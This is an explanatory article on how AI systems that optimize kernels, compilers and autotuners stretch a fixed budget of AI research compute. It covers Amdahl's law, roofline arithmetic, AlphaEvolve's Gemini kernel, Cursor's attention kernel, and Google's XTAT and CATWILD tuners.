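# AI-driven efficiency engineering and how far it stretches a fixed budget of experiment compute

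## What experiment compute is and where it is lost

AI-driven efficiency engineering is the use of AI systems to make AI research software run faster on the chips a laboratory already has. AI research is largely experimental. Researchers train a model in a slightly different way, measure the result and decide what to try next. These experiments run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Much of an accelerator's time is wasted because the software around it leaves it waiting for data, instructions or other chips. Engineers have long worked to reduce this waste by hand. AI systems now help by writing faster low-level code, tuning compilers, searching for more efficient number formats and speeding up the text generation that some kinds of training need.

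Experiment compute is the chip time a research group spends on trial runs rather than on final training runs or serving users. Effective experiment capacity is the number of experiments of a given kind and quality that the group can run with a fixed amount of chip time. Efficiency engineering tries to raise this number without adding chip time.

### Experiments in a frontier laboratory

A language model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. An experiment is usually a small-scale training run. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component, keep everything else the same, and compare the result with the original. In a scaling series, they train the same design at several sizes and fit a curve to the results to predict how a much larger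 model would perform. The largest run uses most of the compute in a series. If each model in a series of four has twice the parameters of the one before and trains on twice the text, each run uses four times as much compute as the last, and the largest accounts for about three quarters of the total.

In a reinforcement learning run, the model generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the run's chip time goes to generating text.

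*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Compute matters most for running experiments, though designing them can also require it, since design may include generating training data. The importance of compute also depends on the experiment's size. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* said that small experiments mainly require time to write the code. They also warned that some algorithms work at large scale but fail at small scale, so a laboratory cannot simply replace one large run with many small ones.

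Coding agents are now lowering the cost of writing an experiment's code. According to Fortune (2026), experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record high in mid-August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that research has many other possible bottlenecks. If an experiment takes less time to write but just as long to run, chip time becomes a larger share of its cost.

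### How a laboratory divides its compute

Companies rarely disclose how they split their chips between research, final training and serving. The best estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, which derives them from press reports and stock-market filings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

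In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Combined, these figures put final training at about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, serving at a little over a quarter, and the rest of research and development at about two thirds. Experiments account for at most that two thirds, because it also includes the compute used to make synthetic data.

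The estimate is partly guesswork. Epoch AI relied on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The reports put research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over several years, and Epoch assumed a two-year spread to get $2 billion for 2024. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs ran for 90 to 165 days. With inputs this uncertain, the 9.6% could easily be 5% or 15%, but experiments and other exploratory work would still far exceed final training.

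Serving has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and development and half serving. OpenAI's cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so each half cost about $8 billion. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, exploratory work used about 45% of the company's compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on training models, which Epoch AI counts as research and development, and $2.7 billion on serving. Spending is rising fast, and the shares may have changed too. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

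These are all shares of spending, and they overstate experiments' share of the computation because experiments use their chips less fully than final runs do, as Denain and Wu point out. The chips cost the same per hour even when researchers are waiting between runs, jobs have failed, or people have stopped to debug.

### One training step through the machine

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text and makes predictions (the forward pass), the program calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and an optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly. Every layer of software and hardware between the researcher's code and the arithmetic can waste time.

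Researchers write the program in Python, usually with a library such as PyTorch or JAX. Python runs on an ordinary processor next to the accelerator. When the program reaches an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the processor sends the accelerator an instruction to start a kernel, a small program that carries out that operation. Sending the instruction takes several microseconds. The library can send instructions ahead of time, which hides the delay completely for large operations but not for small ones. If a kernel finishes in two microseconds and the next instruction arrives five microseconds later, the accelerator is idle most of the time. The accelerator also sits idle when the processor has not finished reading and preparing the next batch of text.

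A compiler may sit between Python and the kernels, translating the researcher's code into instructions for a particular chip. A machine-learning compiler can also merge several operations into a single kernel, which is called fusion, and it chooses how to lay out data in memory and how to split large operations into pieces. Good choices depend on the chip and the matrix sizes, and no formula gives them all. Autotuning is automatic search over these settings, guided by measured or predicted running time. If the compiler misses a chance for fusion or picks a poor setting, the code still gives the right answer but runs more slowly, so people may not notice the problem.

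A kernel divides its work into tiles, small blocks that the chip's processing units handle in parallel. An H100 has 132 of these units, so an operation split into 132 equal tiles finishes in one round, with one tile per unit. A 133rd tile of the same size would need a second round, which leaves 131 units idle and doubles the operation's time. Engineers who write kernels by hand spend much of their effort on calculations like this, and on loading the next tile while the chip is still multiplying the current one.

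### Memory, arithmetic and the roofline

Most of an accelerator's memory sits outside the units that do the arithmetic, so its speed is limited both by how fast it can calculate and by how fast it can move numbers between memory and those units. An H100 can carry out about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per second on 16-bit numbers, and it can move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its main memory. The roofline of an operation is the shortest time these two rates allow, which is the time for the arithmetic or the time for moving the data, whichever is longer.

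To add two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers, at two bytes per number, the chip reads 4 billion bytes and writes 2 billion, which takes 1.8 milliseconds. The additions themselves would take about a thousandth of a millisecond at the chip's peak rate. Memory bandwidth therefore sets the speed, and even a perfectly written kernel would use less than 0.1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

Multiplying two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, needs 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, operations, which take 1.1 milliseconds at the peak rate. The chip also has to read both matrices and write the result, about 400 million bytes in all, which takes 0.12 milliseconds. Here arithmetic sets the limit, because it takes about nine times as long as moving the data.

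Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a computation depends on how many operations it performs per byte moved. On an H100, the threshold is about 295 operations per byte (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). The matrix multiplication performs about 2,700 operations per byte, while the addition performs one for every six bytes.

We can use the same numbers to see why fusion saves time. Suppose the program adds the two lists and then applies a simple function to each sum. If these steps run as two kernels, the second must read the 2 billion bytes that the first has just written and write 2 billion more, and the pair takes 3.0 milliseconds. A fused kernel applies the function before it writes anything, so it takes 1.8 milliseconds, the same as the addition alone. The speedup factor, which is the old running time divided by the new one,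 is about 1.67, with no change in the mathematics.

Numerical precision, the number of bits a program uses to store and multiply each number, affects both limits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of bytes to move, and Epoch AI gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit rate. Both examples could therefore run about twice as fast. But 8-bit numbers are less exact, and a model trained with them may turn out worse.

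### Communication and utilization

Few sizable experiments fit on one GPU. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, and after the backward pass all the GPUs average their corrections to the parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the corrections take up 2 billion bytes at 16 bits, and each GPU sends about twice that with the usual averaging method. This takes 0.08 seconds over a network link that carries 50 billion bytes per second. The arithmetic for a share of 16,384 tokens takes about 0.2 seconds at half the peak rate. If the GPUs calculate first and communicate afterwards, they spend more than a quarter of every step communicating. A better program sends the corrections for each part of the model as soon as they are ready and calculates the rest in the meantime. Larger models, which engineers must split across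 many GPUs, also exchange data within the forward and backward passes, when the GPUs have less other work to do while they wait.

Throughput is the work a job finishes per unit of time, usually measured in tokens per second for training. Utilization, often called model FLOP utilization, is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job achieves. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A billion-parameter model that trains at 50,000 tokens per second on one H100 therefore performs 300 trillion useful operations per second, a utilization of 30%.

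Large, carefully tuned runs do somewhat better. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model on 6,144 TPUs in 2022. In 2024, Meta reported 43% for the largest Llama 3 model on 8,192 H100 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, where each group of GPUs had a smaller batch to work on. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training of the models whose cost they estimated. They chose low values because those models trained on the H800, a chip with the same peak rate as the H100 but slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. These are modelling assumptions, but the roofline gives reason to expect low values, because to generate each token of a single answer, the chip must read every parameter from memory and does only about two operations with each.

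### Faster code on fixed chips

Halving utilization doubles the chip time a run needs. Denain and Wu calculate a run's hours by dividing its total operations by the product of the chip's peak rate and the utilization. Suppose the biggest model in a small scaling series has 800 million parameters and trains on 16 billion tokens. That run needs 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take 72 hours on one H100 at 30% utilization and 144 hours at 15%. All four runs in the series take about 96 hours at 30% utilization, so a researcher with 9,600 GPU-hours can run a hundred such series.

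If AI made every part of every run 1.25 times as fast, each run would take 20% less time, and a budget that covered 100 runs would cover 125. Most improvements speed up only one part of a run, however, and under Amdahl's law they help the whole run only in proportion to the time that part took. This is why a much faster kernel from Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini models by just 1%. Hardware utilization also limits the possible speedup. A run at 41% utilization could go at most 2.4 times as fast with the same operations in the same precision, and the real limit is lower because some of those operations are memory-limited.

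The number of chips is fixed only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate new hardware multiplies it by 1.25 about every two months. A single speedup of that size is therefore a modest gain, and the value of efficiency engineering depends on whether more follow. The gains may multiply, so that five successive improvements of 10% make the code 1.6 times as fast, and the extra experiments may produce AI systems that find the next improvement more easily. Or the gains may run out, because each improvement brings the code closer to the roofline and leaves less to find.

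## Turning a speedup into a number of extra experiments

A faster kernel allows more experiments only by freeing chip time, so its value depends on how much time the old kernel took. The effect on a single job is determined by f, the share of the job's original running time spent in the improved part, and s, that part's speedup factor.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a run takes time T. The part to be improved takes fT and everything else takes (1 − f)T. After the improvement the part takes fT/s and the rest takes as long as before, so the new time is T(1 − f + f/s). Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup factor of the whole run:

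S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If each run becomes S times as fast, a group can do S times as many runs with the same chip time. Suppose attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens, takes a fraction f = 0.2 of a run's time. If attention becomes twice as fast, S is 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11, so a group that could do 100 runs can now do 111. If attention becomes ten times as fast, S is 1.22. Even if attention took no time, S would only reach 1/(1 − f), or 1.25.

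The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He was arguing against computers that combine many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were for managing data, which seemed to require running in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but would probably not cut it to a third. The overhead would therefore limit throughput to between five and seven times that of a sequential computer, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

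The formula assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. On accelerators they often overlap, and then f has to count only the time a part adds to the run, which may be much less than the time it is active. In the earlier example of a training step with 0.2 seconds of arithmetic and 0.08 seconds of communication, full overlap cuts the step to 0.2 seconds, and doubling the network's speed then saves no time. Similarly, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, their analysis of Google's TPUs, that faster accelerator code does not improve the productivity of a job that is waiting for the ordinary processor next to the accelerator.

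### From one job to a whole group's chips

A research group runs many kinds of jobs, and a kernel that helps one kind may do nothing for another. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each kind's share of the chip budget before the improvement, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be their speedup factors from Amdahl's law. To repeat its old work, each kind now needs its old share divided by its factor. The factor for the whole group is therefore

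F = 1 / (w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂ + … + wₙ/Sₙ)

If the group keeps the same mix of experiments, it can run F times as many of each kind.

This is a weighted harmonic mean. John proves in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that it equals the total old time divided by the total new time, and shows that other averages can be badly wrong. In one of her examples, five programs together take 2,000 seconds on an old computer and 1,800 on a new one, so the true speedup is 1.11. The individual speedup factors are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. Their plain average is 1.81, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 1.52. Both are much too high because the program that slowed down had taken half of the total time, while the one that became four times as fast had taken a tenth.

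Engineers often summarize kernel speedups with a geometric mean. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026), for example, reports a geometric mean speedup of 2.32x for eight of Google's TPU kernels. A geometric mean counts every kernel equally, whether it takes 30% of a run or 0.1%, so it cannot be converted into extra experiments. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* gives an example of two computers with the same geometric mean, although one finishes the programs 9.1 times as fast. It recommends measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often it runs.

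Wongpanich and colleagues measure the productivity of Google's fleet by multiplying three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput is the fraction of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once.
- Runtime goodput is the fraction of that time in which jobs make progress that they keep. Starting up does not count, nor does work that a job loses in a crash.
- Program goodput is the time a job's arithmetic would take at the chip's peak rate, divided by the time it actually takes.

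A faster kernel raises program goodput but can lower runtime goodput. Suppose a job holds its chips for ten hours and spends one of them starting up and saving its progress. If the training code becomes 1.25 times as fast, the other nine hours shrink to 7.2, but the hour of overhead remains. Program goodput rises by 25%, runtime goodput falls from 90% to 88%, and the whole job becomes 1.22 times as fast. The effect across a fleet is smaller, because each improvement applies to only some jobs. Wongpanich and colleagues write that a single optimization rarely has a significant effect on program goodput across Google's fleet.

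### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) reports both a kernel's speedup and its effect on a whole training run. An engineer gives the coding agent, also called AlphaEvolve, a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that automatically scores each new version. In each round, the agent picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration from a database of every program scored so far. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a Gemini model for changes, then runs and scores the changed program and adds it to the database. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.

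AlphaEvolve improved a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. An autotuner can make this choice, but engineers have to rerun it whenever a matrix shape changes, which interrupts research. A rule works immediately for any shape, but a good one is hard to write.

Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule on half of these shapes, timing the candidates on real TPUs. The team kept the other half to test whether the rule also worked on shapes not used in the search. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so the kernel still does the same multiplication.

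The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and it reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google now uses it in production. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues compare this with several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares it with weeks.

Amdahl's law also lets us calculate the kernel's share of training time, f, from the two percentages. The fraction of time saved is f(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23, 1 − 1/s is 0.187, so a saving of 0.01 means that f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. A kernel that took no time would therefore have made training only 1/(1 − 0.053) times as fast, adding less than 6% to capacity. The actual saving of 1% frees enough compute for ten extra runs per thousand, if those runs use the kernel as much as Gemini's training does.

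The 5.3% is approximate. The reported 1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8%. If "23% speedup" means 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. The 23% is also an average over kernel inputs, and some shapes come up far more often than others. But the kernel took less than a tenth of training time on any of these readings. Matrix multiplication takes up much more of a large language model's training time, so the rule probably covered only part of it.

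AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google's data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory cannot accept another job even if it has free processors, so those processors are stranded. Google's scheduler, Borg, scores each suitable machine and sends the job to the one with the highest score. AlphaEvolve's rule sets the score to −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. The rule favours machines with plenty of room where the job would use similar shares of the free processors and memory.

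The team tested this rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across the fleet. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But it balances the use of ordinary processors and memory, so the 0.7% does not translate into 0.7% more accelerator time for experiments.

In a separate project, AlphaEvolve sped up attention on GPUs by editing compiler-generated code for a model already widely used for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). The attention kernel became 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster, though Google DeepMind gives the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%. The effect on the whole model depends on attention's share of its running time, which neither publication gives. Researchers benefit only if they receive the freed GPUs or use the same code in their experiments.

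In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the infrastructure gains impressive but wrote that Google had not published enough for him to evaluate them in depth. He asked how many attempts, how much human time and how much computing the results had taken. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses in chip design, caching and databases but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

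### Cursor's attention kernel

A much larger kernel speedup can have almost as small an effect. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes a 2026 project by NVIDIA and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Their AI agents wrote an attention kernel for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B that was 84% faster than one human experts had optimized for the FlashInfer library. When the team installed the kernel in SGLang, a program for serving language models, the time to first token (how long a user waits for an answer to begin) improved by 3%.

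Lin and colleagues estimate that this attention operation takes 2% to 5% of prefill, the stage in which a model processes the prompt before answering. With s = 1.84, Amdahl's law predicts a gain of 0.9% to 2.3%, and even a kernel that took no time would give at most 5.3%. The measured gain of 3% is slightly above the predicted range and would require the operation to take about 6.4% of prefill. Rounding, measurement noise or longer prompts in the test could explain the difference.

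The effect on experiments is even smaller, because a model writing long answers during reinforcement learning spends most of its time producing the answers and little on reading the prompts (prefill). If prefill took 10% of a generation job's time, making prefill 3% faster would allow only 0.3% more jobs.

### Common accounting errors

Percentages cause confusion because time saved and extra work are different quantities. Cutting a job's running time by 40% allows 67% more runs, while making it run 40% faster cuts its time by only 29%. The difference hardly matters for savings of about 1%. The University of Utah lecture slides *Metrics to Evaluate Performance* avoid the problem by using "speedup" only for the ratio of old time to new time. Giving both running times also works.

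Gains can also overlap, when two improvements remove the same waste. The training step described earlier has 0.2 seconds of arithmetic and 0.08 seconds of communication. If the communication starts only when the arithmetic has finished, doubling the network's speed would save 0.04 seconds, or 14% of the step. Running all the communication during the arithmetic would save 0.08 seconds, or 29%. Two teams that each measured their own change might add the figures and report a saving of 43%. But together the changes save only 29%, because a faster network doesn't shorten the step once all the communication runs during the arithmetic. The only reliable way to measure the combined saving is to time the whole job with both changes in place.

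Another error is to quote the best kernel's speedup as the speedup of the whole run. If a kernel takes 5% of a run and becomes three times as fast, the run becomes only 1.03 times as fast, and less if other kernels have slowed down. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of such mistakes, the operating systems researcher Gernot Heiser calls selective benchmarking "the mother of all benchmarking crimes" and includes under it failing to check whether a change makes anything slower.

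Heiser also lists improper baselines. The right baseline is the code the group would otherwise run, and a speedup over anything slower exaggerates the gain. Cursor's agents produced kernels that were on average 38% faster than PyTorch code optimized by a single agent. But their matrix-multiplication kernel reached only 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's carefully tuned library, although it was up to 9% faster on some small inputs. If a group already used cuBLAS and matrix multiplication took half of each run, switching to a kernel with 86% of the speed would leave it with 7.5% fewer runs on the same compute budget. Baselines matter just as much for whole training runs. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to a Google DeepMind post, which does not describe the code Klarna started from.

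The last error is to count chips that researchers never receive. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for research and 1,000 for serving users, and its serving code becomes 1.1 times as fast. This frees 91 chips, which would give researchers 9.1% more if they received them all. If the company uses them to serve more users instead, researchers gain nothing.

Savings on final training runs also free little compute for experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If a faster kernel cut the compute used by final runs by 1% but did not speed up experiments, it would free about 0.1% of the research and development total. Even if all of that went to the other nine tenths, their compute would grow by only about 0.11%.

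### A budget of 1,000 chip-days

Suppose a research group spends 1,000 chip-days a month on 100 ablations at 5 chip-days each, 30 reinforcement learning experiments at 10 chip-days each, and 200 evaluations at 1 chip-day each. AI agents then find two improvements. A kernel that takes 40% of each ablation's running time becomes 1.25 times as fast, and generating rollouts, which takes 70% of each reinforcement learning experiment's, becomes 1.5 times as fast. The evaluations run no faster, because they spend their time waiting for ordinary processors to run tests.

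For the ablations, Amdahl's law gives 1/(0.6 + 0.4/1.25), or 1.09. For reinforcement learning it gives 1/(0.3 + 0.7/1.5), or 1.30.

| Kind of job | Runs | Chip-days before | Speedup factor | Chip-days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 100 | 500 | 1.09 | 460 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | 300 | 1.30 | 230 |
| Evaluations | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 890 |

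The same work now takes 890 chip-days, so F is 1,000/890, or 1.12. If the group keeps the same mix, it can run about 12% more of everything, or 112 ablations, 33 reinforcement learning experiments and 224 evaluations in total. The 12% gain is far less than the 25% for the kernel or the 50% for rollouts, and it does not account for the chip time spent finding and testing the improvements.

The group could also change its mix of experiments. An ablation now takes 4.6 chip-days and a reinforcement learning experiment about 7.7, so the 110 freed chip-days would be enough for 23 more ablations or 14 more reinforcement learning experiments. Using them all for reinforcement learning would raise the number of those experiments by 47% but add no ablations or evaluations. If the company took 60 of the freed chip-days for serving, the group would have 50 left, enough for 5.6% more experiments of each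 kind.

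## Tuning compilers automatically, before and after language models

Programs that search for faster versions of other programs are much older than language models. In 1998, ATLAS tuned matrix multiplication and FFTW tuned Fourier transforms by timing many variants on the user's processor and keeping the fastest. Compilers for machine learning began doing the same in the late 2010s. Google has since used this method across most of its TPU training, so there is a long record of how much it speeds up code that is already good.

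### How the choices multiply

An autotuner for a machine-learning compiler chooses tile sizes, loop order and data layout, and decides which operations to fuse. A matrix multiplication loops over rows, columns and the terms of each sum. The order of these loops determines which numbers are still in fast memory when the chip needs them again. Data layout is the order in which the chip stores a matrix, for example row by row or column by column. If one kernel writes a matrix by rows and the next has to read it by columns, the compiler must add a step that copies the matrix into the new order, which takes time.

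Suppose a tuner is optimizing a single matrix multiplication. It can choose among four tile heights, four tile widths and four lengths for the piece of each sum that the chip handles at once, which makes 64 combinations. The three loops can run in six orders, which raises the total to 384. If the kernel can also load two, three, four or five tiles ahead, there are 1,536 versions. At two seconds to compile and time each one, trying them all takes 51 minutes.

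Suppose this multiplication is one of 20 operations in a row. The compiler can choose whether to fuse the operations at each of the 19 joins, and can store each of the 20 results in either of two layouts. That makes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, possible programs, without counting the choice of tile sizes. Timing them all would take about 35,000 years.

According to *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), a single kernel in XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler, has between 2 and 500,000 valid tile sizes, and a whole program can have up to 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fuse its operations.

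### Learned cost models

A tuner can time only a tiny fraction of these versions, so it needs a cost model, a program that estimates running time without running the code. Engineers can write one by hand, but it is hard to make accurate. A learned cost model is a neural network trained on measured running times instead. A typical search goes like this:

1. The tuner compiles and times a sample of versions on the real chip.
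2. It trains the cost model to predict those times from a description of the code.
3. The model scores thousands of new versions, which takes much less time than running them.
4. The tuner times the few versions with the best scores, keeps the fastest, adds the new measurements to the training data and repeats the process.

The model's predictions can be inaccurate as long as the few versions the tuner then times include a very good one. Google's model represents a kernel as a graph whose nodes are operations. It combines each operation's type and matrix sizes with those of its neighbours, and predicts the kernel's running time from the result. For a whole program, it adds up its kernels' predicted times.

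*TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports that this model made Google's search for tile sizes about 20 times as fast. The paper also releases a dataset for training such models, made by timing open-source machine-learning programs on a TPU. The dataset contains 31 million pairs of a program and a layout choice, and 13 million pairs of a kernel and a tile size. The programs in the layout part average more than 7,700 operations, so even one is hard to fit in an accelerator's memory during training.

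### Early systems and their baselines

AutoTVM, introduced in 2018, was the tuner for TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler. For each operation, engineers wrote a template with blanks for settings such as tile sizes, and AutoTVM filled in the blanks using a learned cost model. TVM's developers reported that complete neural networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as in frameworks that used hand-tuned libraries.

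In Halide, an image-processing language, programmers write what to compute separately from the schedule, which sets the order and tiling of the computation. Adams and colleagues (2019) trained a cost model for an automatic scheduler on hundreds of thousands of random programs and schedules. The scheduler produced code that was on average almost twice as fast as the previous automatic scheduler's, and more than twice as fast when it could also time candidate schedules. It also beat human experts on average.

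Ansor, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020, removed the need for templates by generating the structure of the program as well as its settings. It beat the best existing alternatives by up to 3.8 times on an Intel processor, 2.6 times on an ARM processor and 1.7 times on an NVIDIA GPU. The gain was smallest on the GPU, probably because NVIDIA's own libraries were already very good.

Google's MLGO (2021) replaced two hand-written rules in LLVM, a compiler for ordinary software, with neural networks. The networks are trained in advance, so the compiler does not have to run a new search for each program. One network controls when the compiler copies a function's code into the place that calls it, and it made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's strongest size-saving setting did. The other controls which values stay in the processor's fastest storage, and it let data-centre applications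 handle 0.3% to 1.5% more requests per second.

### Average gains over a production compiler

*A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies tested machine-learning tuners only on inference and compared them with library kernels written mainly for training. The baseline for the paper's tuner, XTAT, was XLA, a compiler that a large team had been improving since 2016.

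XTAT starts from XLA's choices, changes a few and times the result. It keeps faster versions and occasionally accepts a slower one so that the search doesn't get stuck. XLA chooses layouts before fusions, and a new layout can add or remove copies, which leaves the old fusion choices out of date. XTAT therefore switches between tuning layouts and tuning fusions every five steps, and reuses the best known fusion choices for the unchanged parts of the program. It then tries different tile sizes and finally different compiler flags, which control the compiler's general rules.

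The team tuned 150 of Google's production and research models, using ten TPU machines for up to four hours per model. The models became 5% faster on average, but only 43 gained 5% or more. One speech model became 2.4 times as fast, mostly because moving one operation out of a fused kernel allowed a much larger tile and made the kernel 12.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 60% of the model's running time before tuning.

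The 5% may understate what tuning can do for a new model, because XLA's engineers were using the same 150 models to improve the compiler, sometimes with the help of XTAT's results. On heavily used models outside this set, XTAT's average gain was about 15%. But across Google's whole fleet, daily tuning of tile sizes for the busiest kernels was saving only about 2% of TPU computing time by 2023, according to *TpuGraphs*. If experiments saved the same share, a group could do about 20 extra runs per thousand.

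*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that grew out of XTAT. It tunes thousands of programs and tens of thousands of individual operations every day, covering about 70% of the chip time Google spends on TPU training. Tuning tile sizes makes individual operations 10% to 25% faster on average, and tuning compiler flags makes whole programs 5% to 15% faster. Flag tuning accounts for about 80% of the chips saved, because each tuned operation is only a small part of a program.

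If all the jobs in that 70% ran 5% to 15% faster, the training fleet could do about 3% to 10% more work. The actual gain is smaller, because some jobs never use the settings found for them. The gains from flags are also estimates, because CATWILD runs a large program on one TPU and uses a learned model to predict how long communication between chips would take. Its average error is between 2% and 4.8%, depending on the chip, which is large compared with a 5% speedup.

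### Why tuning did not gain more

A tuner can choose only among options that the compiler already has, so it can miss faster methods. In *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent translated GPU kernels from Triton, a popular Python-based kernel language, directly into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. The agent gained most where it used methods that Triton's compiler lacks. For a kernel with one-bit weights, the agent's version unpacked the weights directly into the form that the chip's matrix units need, and ran 3.34 times as fast as Triton's autotuned version.

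Giving a tuner more options can also make the result worse, because it has less time for each. XTAT's average gain was 6.6% when it spent ten minutes on a kernel's tile sizes and then ten on its flags, but only 1.9% when it spent 20 minutes searching all the combinations of the two. Cano and colleagues likewise found it better to tune a few general rules than to make separate choices for every operation.

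Tuning gains less when the existing code is already good. A kernel that already runs at 85% of the speed its roofline allows can become at most 1.18 times as fast. Google's engineers also build some of the tuner's discoveries into the compiler, which gives everyone faster code without tuning but leaves less for the tuner to find. In the CATWILD study, flag tuning gained less on two of the four TPU types, mainly because the compiler's cost models already suited those chips better.

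Tuning also takes time, and researchers want to start their experiments quickly. About 60% of compilations at Google finish within ten seconds, while a search takes an hour to reach 65% to 85% of its eventual gain. CATWILD therefore tunes separately and stores the results for later jobs. Across the fleet, this saves 8 to 30 times what the tuning uses. But new settings usually take one to three weeks to reach users, or two to three days if jobs download them while running. A one-day ablation that runs only once will have finished by then. About a tenth of the chip time in Google's training fleet goes to jobs too short or too small to be worth tuning.

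Changes to a program can also make old tuning results useless. A setting for a whole program applies only to the same program on the same kind and arrangement of chips, so an ablation that makes one layer wider may need a new search. Settings for individual operations are easier to reuse. When input length varies, XLA usually prepares versions for a few fixed sizes and pads shorter inputs. With versions for 512 and 1,024 tokens, a 600-token text has to use the larger one, and 41% of the positions are padding.

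Finally, the owners of jobs using another fifth of the training fleet's chip time opt out of tuning, mainly because they worry about numerical errors. Changing the tiles changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. This is usually harmless, but Cano and colleagues describe a model in which four tile changes together reduced accuracy by 20%, although one such change alone might reduce it by 2%.

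### Helion and CompileIQ

Tuners in 2026 search lower levels of the software stack than earlier ones did. Helion, part of the PyTorch project, lets researchers write a kernel in ordinary Python without choosing tile sizes. Its autotuner generates thousands of Triton versions of the kernel and keeps the fastest. Triton's compiler produces PTX, which NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, turns into machine instructions. Ptxas also determines details such as which values to keep in the chip's fastest storage and the order in which instructions run. Kernel tuners used to leave ptxas at its default settings.

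NVIDIA's CompileIQ also searches these settings, using what NVIDIA describes as an evolutionary search, which combines and changes the best settings found so far. The company argues that even tiny gains matter because two families of kernels account for more than 90% of the computing in AI inference.

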